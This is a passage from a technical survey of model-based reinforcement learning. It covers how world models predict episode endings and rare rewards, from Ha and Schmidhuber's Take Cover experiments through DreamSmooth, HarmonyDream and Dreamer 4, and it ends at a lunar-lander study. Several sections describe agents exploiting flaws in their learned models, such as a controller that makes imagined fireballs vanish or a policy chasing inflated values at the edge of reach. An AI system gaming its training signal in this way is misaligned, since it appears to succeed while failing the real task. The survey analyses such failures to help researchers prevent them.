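Some tasks reward an agent mainly for staying alive, so most of what it learns in a world model depends on when the model predicts an ending. In the best-known early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of *Take Cover*, a scenario in VizDoom, the research version of the shooter *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player moves left or right to dodge them. The game gives no points, so Ha and Schmidhuber used the number of steps survived as the score. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 steps on average.

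### A dream without fireballs

The system has no reward head, since every step survived is worth 1. It consists of three networks:

- An image encoder compresses each 64 × 64 frame into 64 numbers.
- A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts a probability distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers. It also predicts the probability that the player has died.
- A controller chooses the action. It multiplies the 64 frame numbers and the 1,024 values in the recurrent network's memory by one weight each and adds them up. The sum decides whether the player moves left, moves right or stays put.

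Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained the encoder and the recurrent network on them. They then evolved the controller's 1,088 weights inside the model, testing 64 versions at a time on 16 imagined episodes each and favouring those that survived longest.

An imagined episode ends when the predicted probability of death passes 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing a random outcome from the probability, because death is rare at any single step. With random draws, a perfect player facing a 0.1% chance of false death at each step would have only a 12% chance of lasting 2,100 steps. The cut-off removes those false endings, but it also means that the player always survives a hit with a predicted 45% chance of death.

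In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller reads the recurrent network's memory, which is like giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and describes such an agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

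To fix this, they made the model more random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the model samples unlikely outcomes. The usual method raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of shooting at τ = 1, the chance is about 16% at τ = 1.3 and about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1. In the experiment, the model's monsters never shot at τ = 0.1, whatever the agent did.

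Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game over 100 episodes. The table gives average steps survived, with standard deviations:

| Temperature in the model | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
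| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say that the one trained at τ = 0.1 did worse than random, but the gap of 17 steps has a standard error of about 12, so it could be due to chance. At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in the model.

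Choosing among these controllers by their scores in the model would have meant picking the worst one. The best temperature, 1.15, could be identified only by testing the controllers in the real game. (Ha's guide to the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), gives the code's setting as 1.25.) The table has only one result per temperature, so some of the difference between 1.00 and 1.15 could be luck in training.

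The experiment doesn't separate errors in the dynamics from errors in death prediction. If fireballs never form, the dynamics are wrong, but predicting survival is correct because nothing hits the player. A controller would also score about 2,100 if fireballs did hit it but the predicted probability of death stayed below 50%. Raising the temperature directly changes only how the model samples frames, so the improvement suggests that the dynamics were at least part of the problem. To measure errors in death prediction, someone could decode the imagined frames, mark each one in which a fireball hits the player, and compare the marks with the predicted deaths.

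Image quality was a poor guide to how well the controller performed. The encoder didn't always reproduce the right number of monsters, yet a controller trained on its output beat the top leaderboard score. It also reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which has no effect on play. In a car-racing task, the encoder lost road tiles that mattered. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that training the encoder together with a reward predictor might make it preserve the details the task needs.

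### What a missed fall is worth

Simulated walking robots are a less extreme case, because they earn reward for speed as well as for staying upright. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) lists the rules for two standard ones. Hopper, the one-legged robot from the time-limit experiments, gets

$$r = \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1$$

where $a$ is the vector of motor commands. The episode ends if the body's height drops to 0.7 or its tilt reaches 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The two-legged Walker2d has the same reward, but its episodes end if its height drops to 0.8 or reaches 2.0, or if its tilt reaches 1 radian. Documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the same limits for Hopper and a time limit of 1,000 steps.

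Because episodes stop when the robot falls, the recordings contain no steps with the robot on the ground. A reward head trained on them learns only from states that earn the 1-point bonus for being upright, so it will probably predict the bonus for a fallen robot too. If the model fails to end the episode at the fall, the imagined robot keeps receiving the bonus.

Suppose a good runner earns 2 points per step, 1 for speed and 1 for being upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, running forever is worth 200. The robot can also lunge forward, which earns 3 points but makes it fall and ends the episode, so the lunge is worth 3. If the model misses this fall and predicts that the robot lies still while collecting the upright bonus forever, the lunge appears to be worth 3 + 0.99 × 100 = 102. A good runner would still choose to run, because 102 is less than 200.

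A beginner might prefer the lunge, because a robot that can stay up for only 50 more steps has a value of about 79, assuming the model recognizes its ordinary falls. If the model misses the lunge's fall and also predicts that the fallen robot keeps sliding forward at its old speed, the lunge appears to be worth 201, and even the perfect runner should prefer it. The damage from a missed fall therefore depends on what the reward head predicts for states that never occur in the data.

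Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the endings. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* also uses versions of Hopper and Walker2d that never end early and instead subtract $3(z-1.3)^2$ from the reward, where $z$ is the height. At a height of 0.7, where the standard Hopper episode would end, the penalty is 1.08, which cancels the bonus for being upright. A network can learn this smooth penalty more easily than a sudden ending, but success on these versions isn't evidence that a model can predict falls.

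### Termination rules written by hand

Some of the best-known results on the standard robots come from models that didn't have to learn when a fall ends the episode. MBPO, introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), trains several networks to predict the next state and reward, but not whether the episode ends. In the released code, a short hand-written function for each robot checks the predicted state against the environment's true limits. The code for MOPO, a 2020 method that builds on MBPO, does the same. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library for this kind of research, lets users choose between learned and hand-written rewards but requires them to supply a termination function. Its example imports a ready-made termination function for Hopper.

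A correct termination rule can still give the wrong result if the predicted state is wrong. If the robot's true height is 0.69 and the model predicts 0.71, the rule lets the episode continue when it should end. *RIFT* (2026) also applies the true termination function to synthetic data, so its theoretical analysis includes each state's distance from the boundary where episodes end.

MBPO's agents showed little sign of exploiting such errors. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. The termination rule may be one reason for the underestimates, because a single random error that takes an upright robot past the limit ends the imagined episode, while an error in the other direction has no comparable effect. MBPO also used short rollouts and kept collecting real data, so these results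 don't show what would happen with a learned termination rule or with recordings alone.

Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, note that offline methods, which learn only from recordings, usually assume access to the true termination rule, whereas online methods learn it. They trained an agent on recordings from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Replacing the true termination rule with a small learned network reduced the agent's total score over eight datasets from 461.8 to 232.6, out of a possible 800. On the four datasets labelled "diverse", the total fell from 233.2 to 66.8, and on one of those, from a large maze, the score fell from 60.2 to zero.

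This is an oracle substitution in reverse, and it shows that errors in predicted endings alone can halve an agent's score. It is limited as evidence about walking robots because the ending in AntMaze marks success rather than a fall, and because results varied widely between training runs. Park and Lee also don't report how often the learned network was wrong or in which direction, so a better classifier might have recovered much of the loss.

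By contrast, *Performance comparison of model-based and model-free deep reinforcement learning methods*, a bachelor's thesis by Hucko, found that predicting termination made no long-term difference and slowed early learning. Hucko added termination prediction to SimPLe, an Atari world model that originally lacked it, and tested it on *Breakout*, where longer episodes go with higher scores. But the agent destroyed only about 5 bricks per episode, compared with 13 for one trained in the real game, so other faults may have hidden any benefit.

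The model may also have learned little about endings because of its training loss. Hucko gave each loss a floor of 0.03, below which further improvement has no effect on training. If an episode ends once in about 300 steps, a network that assigns every step the same 1-in-300 chance of ending already has an average loss of about 0.022. If the floor applied to the average loss, training would not have pushed such a network to learn which steps were endings. Because the simulation used the more likely of the two outcomes, the network would never have ended an episode.

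Newer systems more often learn the rule for when an episode ends. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds a termination output to a model that estimates how well a policy would perform without running it. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* adds a termination output to TD-MPC2, a widely used planning system, and trains it with the rest of the model. By January 2026, TD-MPC2's code handled tasks with endings, according to *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other recent systems lacked termination prediction, so that paper added it before testing them on robots that can fall.

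A learned rule can produce the right rate of endings but label the wrong steps as endings. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) generates synthetic robot data one step at a time and labels the endings with 50 decision trees, which suit the task because the true rule is a set of sharp thresholds. Endings make up less than 1% of the steps in some of the datasets, so *FaST* sets the cut-off to match the rate of endings in the real data. With 5,000 endings per million steps, the total would be right even if the classifier missed 2,500 real endings and wrongly labeled 2,500 other steps as endings.

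The classifier could learn to recognize the simulator's automatic reset instead of a fall. It takes the next state as an input, and Campa and colleagues say that the next state recorded at an ending comes from the reset. They exclude endings when they train the dynamics for this reason, but the classifier still trains on those records. Agents trained on data from their model did about as well as agents trained on data from a much slower diffusion model, so any such error wasn't disastrous. But without a run using the true rule for endings, we can't tell how much it hurt the agents' performance.

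### Ending imagined episodes on purpose

In the methods above, a false ending is a mistake. *MOReL* (2020) introduced a method that creates false endings deliberately to keep an offline agent away from situations the data doesn't cover. It trains several dynamics models on the same recordings and compares their predictions. If they disagree by more than a set threshold about what an action will do, MOReL classifies that combination of state and action as unknown. The imagined episode then moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave:

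$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT, with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \text{the learned prediction} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unknown combinations also receive a reward of $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a large number. All others keep the environment's reward.

For Hopper, an ending worth zero would be enough to deter the agent, since a robot that stays up can expect a positive return. The penalty matters in tasks with negative rewards, where a HALT state worth zero would attract the agent. If each step gives a reward of -1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a penalty above 100 makes halting worse than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that also ends imagined episodes in unfamiliar territory, but with a reward of zero instead of a large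 penalty. That could cause the same problem in tasks with negative rewards unless the designer shifts the rewards first.

HALT protects against missed falls only if the models disagree about them. If they all learned the same mistake from the same recordings, they will agree, and the method will treat the mistaken prediction as reliable. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both MOReL and MOPO assume the reward function is known, so the original method doesn't address errors in predicted reward either.

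### Short rollouts and the edge of reach

Most of these methods also keep rollouts short so that errors don't build up. In MBPO's Hopper experiments, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of using a model, and 200-step rollouts did worse than shorter ones even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that short rollouts cause another problem, which gets worse when the model is perfect.

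Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics in offline methods with the real simulator and changed nothing else. The table shows normalized scores, where 100 is roughly expert level. MOBILE, which was among the best existing methods, penalizes uncertain predictions. With exact dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL all vanish, and the exact-dynamics results for MOBILE apply to all three. RAVL is the method Sims and colleagues propose instead.

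| Robot | Recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper | mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper | medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d | mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d | medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| HalfCheetah | medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
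| HalfCheetah | mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah | medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |

The trouble comes from states that a rollout can reach only on its last step. Suppose every rollout starts at state A and goes through B and C to D, where it stops. The algorithm updates its value estimates for A, B and C, and it uses the value of D to compute the target for C. But no rollout continues from D, so nothing corrects D's value. If the estimate for D is 40 points too high, the error raises the targets by 39.6 points at C, 39.2 at B and 38.8 at A. The policy then learns to head for D. Since one network estimates all four values, raising C's estimate can also raise D's, which pushes the next round of targets higher still.

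Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, using rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for states at the edge of its reach, and finally ignored the reward altogether. When they inserted the correct values at those states, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task.

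Reward errors can't explain the collapse. On the standard robots, value estimates grew past 10 billion, which would require rewards of around 100 million per step. The learned models predicted ordinary rewards, averaging 2.37 points per step on one Hopper dataset, against 2.44 in the real simulator. The runs with exact dynamics also had correct rewards, and presumably correct endings, since the method applies the termination rule to the predicted state. An agent can therefore fail completely even when its world model gets the dynamics, rewards and endings right.

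At the cut-off, the algorithm uses the next state's value, which is a mistake for states at the edge of reach because it never updates their values. Using the next state's value at a time limit worked in the grid game described earlier because an episode could start from any square, so every square's value was updated. A real termination avoids this problem because the algorithm doesn't use the next state's value at all, and MOReL's HALT state works the same way. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertainty had been helping largely by accident, because uncertain states tend to be the ones at the edge.

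HalfCheetah, the robot least affected, is also the only one of the three whose episodes never end early. That may be a coincidence, because rollout length also differed, at least for RAVL. Sims and colleagues used five-step rollouts on these HalfCheetah datasets and one-step rollouts on the Hopper and Walker2d ones, so the table can't separate the effect of early endings from that of rollout length.

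RAVL trains at least ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The estimates differ most for states on which the networks have never been updated, so using the lowest one reduces the targets most where the estimates are least reliable. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) describes another method, which stops a rollout when it reaches unfamiliar states and leaves the last step out of the value updates. That step then neither counts as an ending nor relies on an untrained estimate. Agents that keep playing in the real environment, as DreamerV3 does, have some protection because later rollouts can start from the states they reach there.

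## Rare rewards that the model leaves out: DreamerV3 and reward smoothing

The simulated walking robots earn some reward at every step, so a reward head has many examples to learn from. Many other tasks give most of their reward at a few moments, such as when a block lands in a bin. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward head often predicts no reward at those moments, and that the agent then fails to learn the behaviour that earns it.

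### Why a reward head learns to predict zero

Suppose an episode has a single reward of 1, at step 50, and the reward head trains with squared error. If the head predicts the reward one step late, it is wrong by 1 at both step 50 and step 51, for a total loss of 2. If it predicts zero at every step, it is wrong only at step 50, for a loss of 1. Lee and colleagues propose that trained heads leave out rare rewards because predicting a reward at slightly the wrong time gives a higher loss than not predicting it at all.

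Predicting the exact step at which a reward arrives can be very hard. In one of the paper's tasks, the reward comes when a block first touches a bin, but the camera doesn't show the moment of contact. The frames just before and just after it look almost the same, even to a person.

This arithmetic doesn't fully explain why the reward disappears altogether, because the head could also spread its prediction over several steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on any of five similar-looking steps, the best prediction under squared error is 0.2 for each, which still adds up to the full reward. The total loss is then 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. That is a 20% improvement, but with fifty similar steps it shrinks to 2%, so training does little to push a network with many other things to learn toward spreading its prediction.

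DreamerV3 trains its reward head with a "two-hot" loss instead of squared error. Each target puts all its weight on the two preset reward values nearest the true reward. The timing problem remains, because a head that confidently predicts the reward one step late makes two large errors, while one that confidently predicts zero at both steps makes only one.

### What DreamerV3 missed

Lee and colleagues looked for missing rewards in four tasks that combine rare, large rewards with small, frequent ones:

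| Task | What the agent has to do | Rare rewards | Frequent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk | Use a robot arm to push one block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order | 300 for each finished subtask | Usually 0 to 10 per step, for moving objects closer to their targets |
| Hand | Turn a block in a simulated robot hand to a series of orientations | 300 for each orientation | Penalties for distance from the goal |
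| Earthmoving | Pick up rocks with a wheel loader and dump them in a truck | For loading and dumping rocks | For moving rocks toward the truck |
| Crafter | Gather, craft and survive in a flat world similar to Minecraft | 1 for the first time the player reaches each of 22 achievements | Small gains and losses as health changes |

In all four environments, DreamerV3's reward head left out rare rewards unless they were easy to predict. In RoboDesk, it did not reliably predict the reward for completing the second subtask, and the agent learned the first subtask and then got stuck. In Earthmoving, it missed the reward for dumping rocks in the truck, and the agent often dropped them outside it. The agent probably learned to bring rocks to the truck because the model still predicted the frequent rewards for carrying them toward it. But the model predicted little more reward for dumping rocks in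 the truck than for dumping them beside it.

In Crafter, the head predicted no reward for most achievements. An achievement gives a reward only the first time the player unlocks it, so the model has to track what the player has already done as well as recognize what is happening now.

These matches between omissions and failures don't show what caused what. An agent that rarely finishes the second subtask records few examples of the reward for it, so bad predictions and bad behaviour can sustain each other.

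### Spreading a reward over neighbouring steps

DreamSmooth changes the training data and leaves the model alone. After each episode, it replaces every recorded reward with a weighted average of the rewards at nearby steps:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward recorded $i$ steps after step $t$, $f_i$ is its weight, and $L$ is the number of steps the average extends in each direction. Lee and colleagues tried three sets of weights, or kernels. The uniform kernel gives equal weight to nine steps, the Gaussian kernel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps, and the exponential moving average (EMA) uses only present and past rewards. The agent learns only from the smoothed rewards.

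A RoboDesk subtask is worth 300 points. The uniform kernel spreads these evenly over nine steps, from four before the event to four after it, with 33.3 points on each. The Gaussian kernel gives about 40 points at the event, 24 three steps away and 5 six steps away.

With smoothing, small timing errors add much less to the loss. If the uniform kernel spreads a reward of 1 over nine steps, a prediction with the right shape that comes one step late has a squared error of 2/81, or about 0.02. Predicting zero throughout has an error of 9/81, or about 0.11. Predicting the reward gives a lower error than predicting zero as long as the timing is off by no more than four steps.

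Smoothing can change the total reward near the end of an episode, because the average uses the last reward again in place of the missing steps. With the uniform kernel, a reward of 1 on the last step becomes 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 and 5/9 over the last five steps, which adds up to 1.67, while the same reward one step earlier adds up to only 0.67. This has little effect when the large rewards come mid-episode, but it would distort a task that rewards success on the final step.

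A kernel that uses only past rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because it only delays the reward. The exact formula enlarges each delayed share to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 split in half becomes 0.5 now and 0.505 one step later, which still add up to 1 after discounting. The proof in *DreamSmooth* relies on a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues about changes to a reward function that don't change the best policy. The proof assumes that the state includes the history of the episode, since the smoothed reward depends on earlier steps.

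Kernels that use future rewards have no such guarantee. With these kernels, the smoothed reward at a step depends on what the agent does next, which the head can only predict from how the agent behaved in the recordings. The uniform kernel places 4/9 of each reward before the event. If the agent in the recordings almost always dropped the block once it was above the bin, the head learns to predict up to 44% of the reward for the approach alone. A new policy could collect that share in imagination without letting go of the block, until real play corrects the prediction.

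### Gains on three tasks

With smoothing, the reward head predicted most of the rare rewards. The Gaussian and uniform kernels clearly improved DreamerV3's performance on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, in three training runs each. EMA helped too, but generally less. Smoothing made little difference on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and six Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict. Smoothing also helped two other algorithms, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the Hand task, although MBPO first needed 100 recorded episodes from a trained DreamerV3 agent.

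Lee and colleagues then tested other explanations for the missing rewards on RoboDesk:

- **Too few examples.** They filled half of the training data with sequences that contained a rare reward. The agent did better than plain DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothing, so scarcity is part of the problem. This remedy also requires someone to decide which rewards count as rare.
- **Too small a network.** Enlarging the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.
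- **The wrong loss.** Squared error didn't solve the problem, and absolute error made performance much worse. That fits the theory, because the best prediction under absolute error is the median, which is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not. Smoothing helped with all three losses.

DreamSmooth concludes that reward prediction is one of the main bottlenecks in model-based reinforcement learning, on the grounds that nothing else changed when performance improved. Babaeizadeh and colleagues had already linked reward accuracy to task performance in 2020, but only for tasks with frequent rewards. The conclusion is plausible, but smoothing also changes the reward the agent learns from, moving part of it to before the event. That could make learning easier even with a perfect reward head. Smoothing the rewards of an agent that has no world model would be a useful check, since any gain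 there couldn't come from better reward prediction.

### Invented rewards in Crafter

Crafter is the exception. The agents reached 19 of its 22 achievements at least once, and smoothing made the reward head more accurate on 15 of those. But agents trained with the Gaussian and uniform kernels scored worse than plain DreamerV3.

Lee and colleagues suspect false positives, meaning rewards that the head predicts when nothing has happened. Their accuracy measure can't detect these because it only checks whether the prediction at the exact step of a real event exceeds half of the target value. It therefore measures recall (the share of real events that the head predicts) but not precision (the share of predicted events that are real). With the uniform kernel, an achievement gives a reward of 0.11 on each of nine steps, so nine false predictions of that size give the imagined agent as much reward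 as a real achievement.

To test the idea, they compared the symmetric uniform kernel with one that uses only past rewards and one that uses only future rewards. The past-only kernel scored best, followed by the symmetric kernel and then the future-only kernel. The two kernels that use future rewards also produced more false positives. The comparison can't show whether their lower scores came from the false positives or from the missing guarantee about the best policy. In practice these may be the same fault, in which the head predicts a reward when the agent only seems about to earn one.

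EMA, which also uses only past rewards, did better in Crafter than the Gaussian and uniform kernels, but it may have smoothed the rewards very little. With the setting of 0.3 used there, the printed formula leaves 30% of a reward on its original step, but the code printed next to it leaves 70%.

A reward head that detects more real events can therefore still be worse for training an agent. The harm from false positives probably depends on the task. Crafter has many sources of reward and many situations that resemble them, whereas a RoboDesk agent has only three subtasks to complete.

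Later attempts at smoothing have also had mixed results. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing helped in most environments but hurt in the most complex one, and that using it from the start of training made performance much worse. *SLOPE* (2026) tried smoothing on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark without any frequent rewards, and found no significant gain. Smoothing does little for an agent that rarely reaches the reward, and in the DreamSmooth tasks, frequent rewards had helped lead the agent to it.

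### One reward against thousands of pixel values

A reward head can also fail because the latent state lacks the information needed to predict the reward. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. DreamerV2's image loss, like DreamerV3's, adds up errors over thousands of pixel values. The reward loss was about 100 times smaller, so training shaped the latent state mostly to reproduce images.

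When Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100, agents learned Meta-World tasks much faster. The best weight was 100 for pulling up a lever and 10 for pulling a handle sideways. Removing the image loss made results worse and less consistent.

They also trained models with different reward weights on the same recordings and compared their predictions for an attempt in which the robot fails to lift the lever. The model with the default weight had learned to link the lever's movement to the robot's, and it predicted the wrong movements and rewards. The model with a reward weight of 100 tracked whether the lever had moved. In this example the reward error came with an error in the dynamics, so a better reward head on the same latent state might not have fixed it.

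HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically by minimizing

$$\mathcal L = \sum_i \left[\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathcal L_i + \ln(1+\sigma_i)\right]$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is the image, reward or dynamics loss and $\sigma_i$ is a positive number that the system learns along with the model. Raising $\sigma_i$ shrinks the first term and increases the second, so it settles at a value that depends on the size of the loss. If the second term were $\ln\sigma_i$, the best $\sigma_i$ would equal the average loss, and every weighted loss would come out at 1. But a reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, and very large weights made training unstable. Adding 1 inside the logarithm reduces that weight to about 9.5. With an image loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1, the weighted losses come out at 0.99 and 0.62.

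The method raised performance on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. Its success rate exceeded 75% on Push and 90% on Assembly, two hard Meta-World tasks on which DreamerV2 learned nothing useful. It gained 28 and 50 points on two tasks from RLBench, another robot benchmark. Those tasks give frequent rewards, so an underweighted reward loss can do harm even when rewards aren't rare.

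Rebalancing the losses also helped DreamerV3. Its two-hot reward loss is larger than DreamerV2's squared error, but on RLBench it was still about 100 times smaller than the image loss. On Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games with about two hours of play each, rebalancing raised DreamerV3's average from 108% of human performance to 136.5%. About half of that increase came from one game, *Gopher*, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043. The median also rose, from 42% to 67%, so other games improved too. The gain was marginal in Crafter, where the images are simple and the important objects are easy to see.

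These results support giving rewards more weight, but learning to predict images also made the reward predictions more accurate. On held-out recordings, a model trained with both losses had an average squared reward error of 0.379, about 9% lower than the 0.416 of a model trained without the image loss.

Loss balancing and smoothing also address different faults. A larger reward weight can make the latent state keep a small but important object, but it can't reveal exactly when a block touches a bin if the camera doesn't show the contact.

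### Sorting rewards into bins

Predicting probabilities for a set of reward sizes, or bins, turns a regression problem into a classification problem. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 bins for both rewards and returns. DreamerV3's two-hot targets put weight on two neighbouring bins, whereas Simulus blurs each target with a narrow bell curve, a method called HL-Gauss. With its settings, a reward of 1 is spread over about four bins. The blur is across reward sizes, not time steps, so it doesn't help a head that can't predict which step the reward falls on.

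Simulus may also underestimate large rewards when they are uncertain, because of how it converts the bins back into a reward. Its bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where a positive reward $r$ becomes $\ln(1+r)$, and the head averages on that scale before converting back. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a 300-point reward and otherwise no reward. DreamerV3 averages the rewards themselves and predicts 30. The formula in *Simulus* gives an average of 10% of $\ln 301$, or 0.57, which converts back to $e^{0.57} - 1$, or about 0.77. For a 10% chance of a reward of 1, the difference is small (0.07 instead of 0.1). *Horizon Imagination* trains its reward output with squared error on similarly compressed values, so it should have the same bias.

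Cohen and colleagues switched off the parts of Simulus one at a time on eight Atari games and eight control tasks. Performance fell without the bins, but it fell most without the extra reward for exploring situations the world model is uncertain about. They switched off the bins for rewards and returns together, so the test doesn't show how much the reward head contributed.

### Dreamer 4 and other recent systems

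Recent systems still include special handling for rare rewards, which suggests that the bottleneck persists. In Dreamer 4's Minecraft recordings, the only rewards are for completing one of 20 tasks. Hafner and colleagues kept the two-hot reward head and added three measures relevant to the problems above.

The reward head predicts the current reward and the rewards for the next eight steps. Each rare reward therefore appears in up to nine training targets, but its timing doesn't change. Much like HarmonyDream, the system also keeps the video loss from outweighing the reward loss, by dividing each loss by a running estimate of its typical size.

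Finally, half of the training sequences come from stretches of play that complete a task. The video-prediction loss applies only to the other half, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations". A video model trained on the extra successes would generate successful attempts too often. The reward head does train on them, so it may overestimate the chance of a reward in ambiguous situations.

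The policy update reduces the effect of some of these errors, because it uses only the sign of each advantage. Predicting a reward of 0.6 instead of 1 often won't change the sign, but leaving the reward out can.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. Training in imagination worked better than copying human play alone, and the improvement was largest for the hardest items. A reward head that missed most successes is unlikely to have produced that pattern. But these results don't show which of the three measures mattered, and Hafner and colleagues compared design choices on speed and video quality, not reward accuracy.

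The reproduction of Dreamer 4 in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) keeps both the multi-step reward head and the rescaling of each loss. *AirDreamer* (2026), which trains a drone to navigate with sparse rewards, keeps DreamerV3's two-hot head unchanged. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) trains more on recordings with high returns, poorly reconstructed images or large value errors, and adds a bonus for exploring where several models disagree about the reward. Together, these changes sped up learning, particularly when rewards were sparse. *WoVR* (2026), a system for training robot policies, handles rare rewards with a separate classifier that checks each generated frame for success. It also offers a denser reward, for which a vision-language model grades progress on an 11-level scale, and its training data is rebalanced so that common levels don't crowd out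 rare ones.

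## A simulated moon lander: terminal rewards that fade in imagination

A world model can also learn to predict a rare reward reasonably well from observations, yet predict much less of it in imagination. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*, found this in a simulated moon lander. Their model predicts most of the penalty for a crash when it receives the observation of the crash, but only about a tenth when it has to imagine the same crash half a second ahead.

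The current version of the paper, from October 2026, also withdraws a claim made in its first two versions, one of which was titled *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models*. Those versions introduced a measure called the Reward Observability Fraction and claimed that it could identify, from recorded data alone, which checkpoint of a world model (a copy saved at some point in training) would work best for planning. Older abstracts containing the claim still circulate.

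### Points for flying and points for landing

In LunarLander, a small spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. At each step the agent fires the main engine, fires the left or right thruster, or does nothing. Gymnasium's official documentation page *Lunar Lander* lists the eight numbers the agent observes: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground.

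Most of the reward is shaping, meaning frequent small rewards that guide the agent toward the goal. The simulator gives every situation a score

$$\phi = -100\,(\text{distance from the pad} + \text{speed} + |\text{tilt}|) + 10 \times (\text{legs on the ground})$$

and pays the change in $\phi$ at each step, minus a little for fuel. Oleg Klimov's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, puts the starting point at a distance of 1.41 in these units. Ignoring the initial push, $\phi$ therefore rises from −141 to +20 over a perfect landing, for a total of about 161 points.

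The last step instead gives −100 if the lander's body hits the ground or the lander leaves the screen sideways, and +100 if it comes to rest. (The documentation calls this an additional reward, but in the code it replaces the shaping reward for that step.) A good landing earns roughly 230 points, after losing about 30 for fuel. An episode counts as solved at 200 points, which the lander can't reach without the final bonus.

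Two flags inside the simulator decide most of these endings. One records that the lander's body has touched the ground, and the physics engine sets the other when the lander stops moving. The observation contains neither flag, so when a lander has just settled, the observation can be the same one step before the bonus as when the bonus arrives.

Smolyanskiy measured how much this matters in an earlier version of the paper, by training small networks to predict the reward directly from recorded observations. The table shows the share of the variation in reward that they explained:

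| Input to the network | All steps | Without final steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation and action | 29% | 67% |
| The same, plus the next observation | 59.5% | 97.1% |

Final steps make up less than 1% of the data, but leaving them out reduces the unexplained share from about 40% to 3% when the network has both observations. Almost all the difficulty in predicting this reward therefore comes from the end of an episode.

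### An hour of flight data and a half-second planner

The training data come from 872 episodes flown by two people, with a deliberate mix of clean landings, near misses and crashes. The episodes total 180,916 steps, or about an hour of flight at 50 steps per second.

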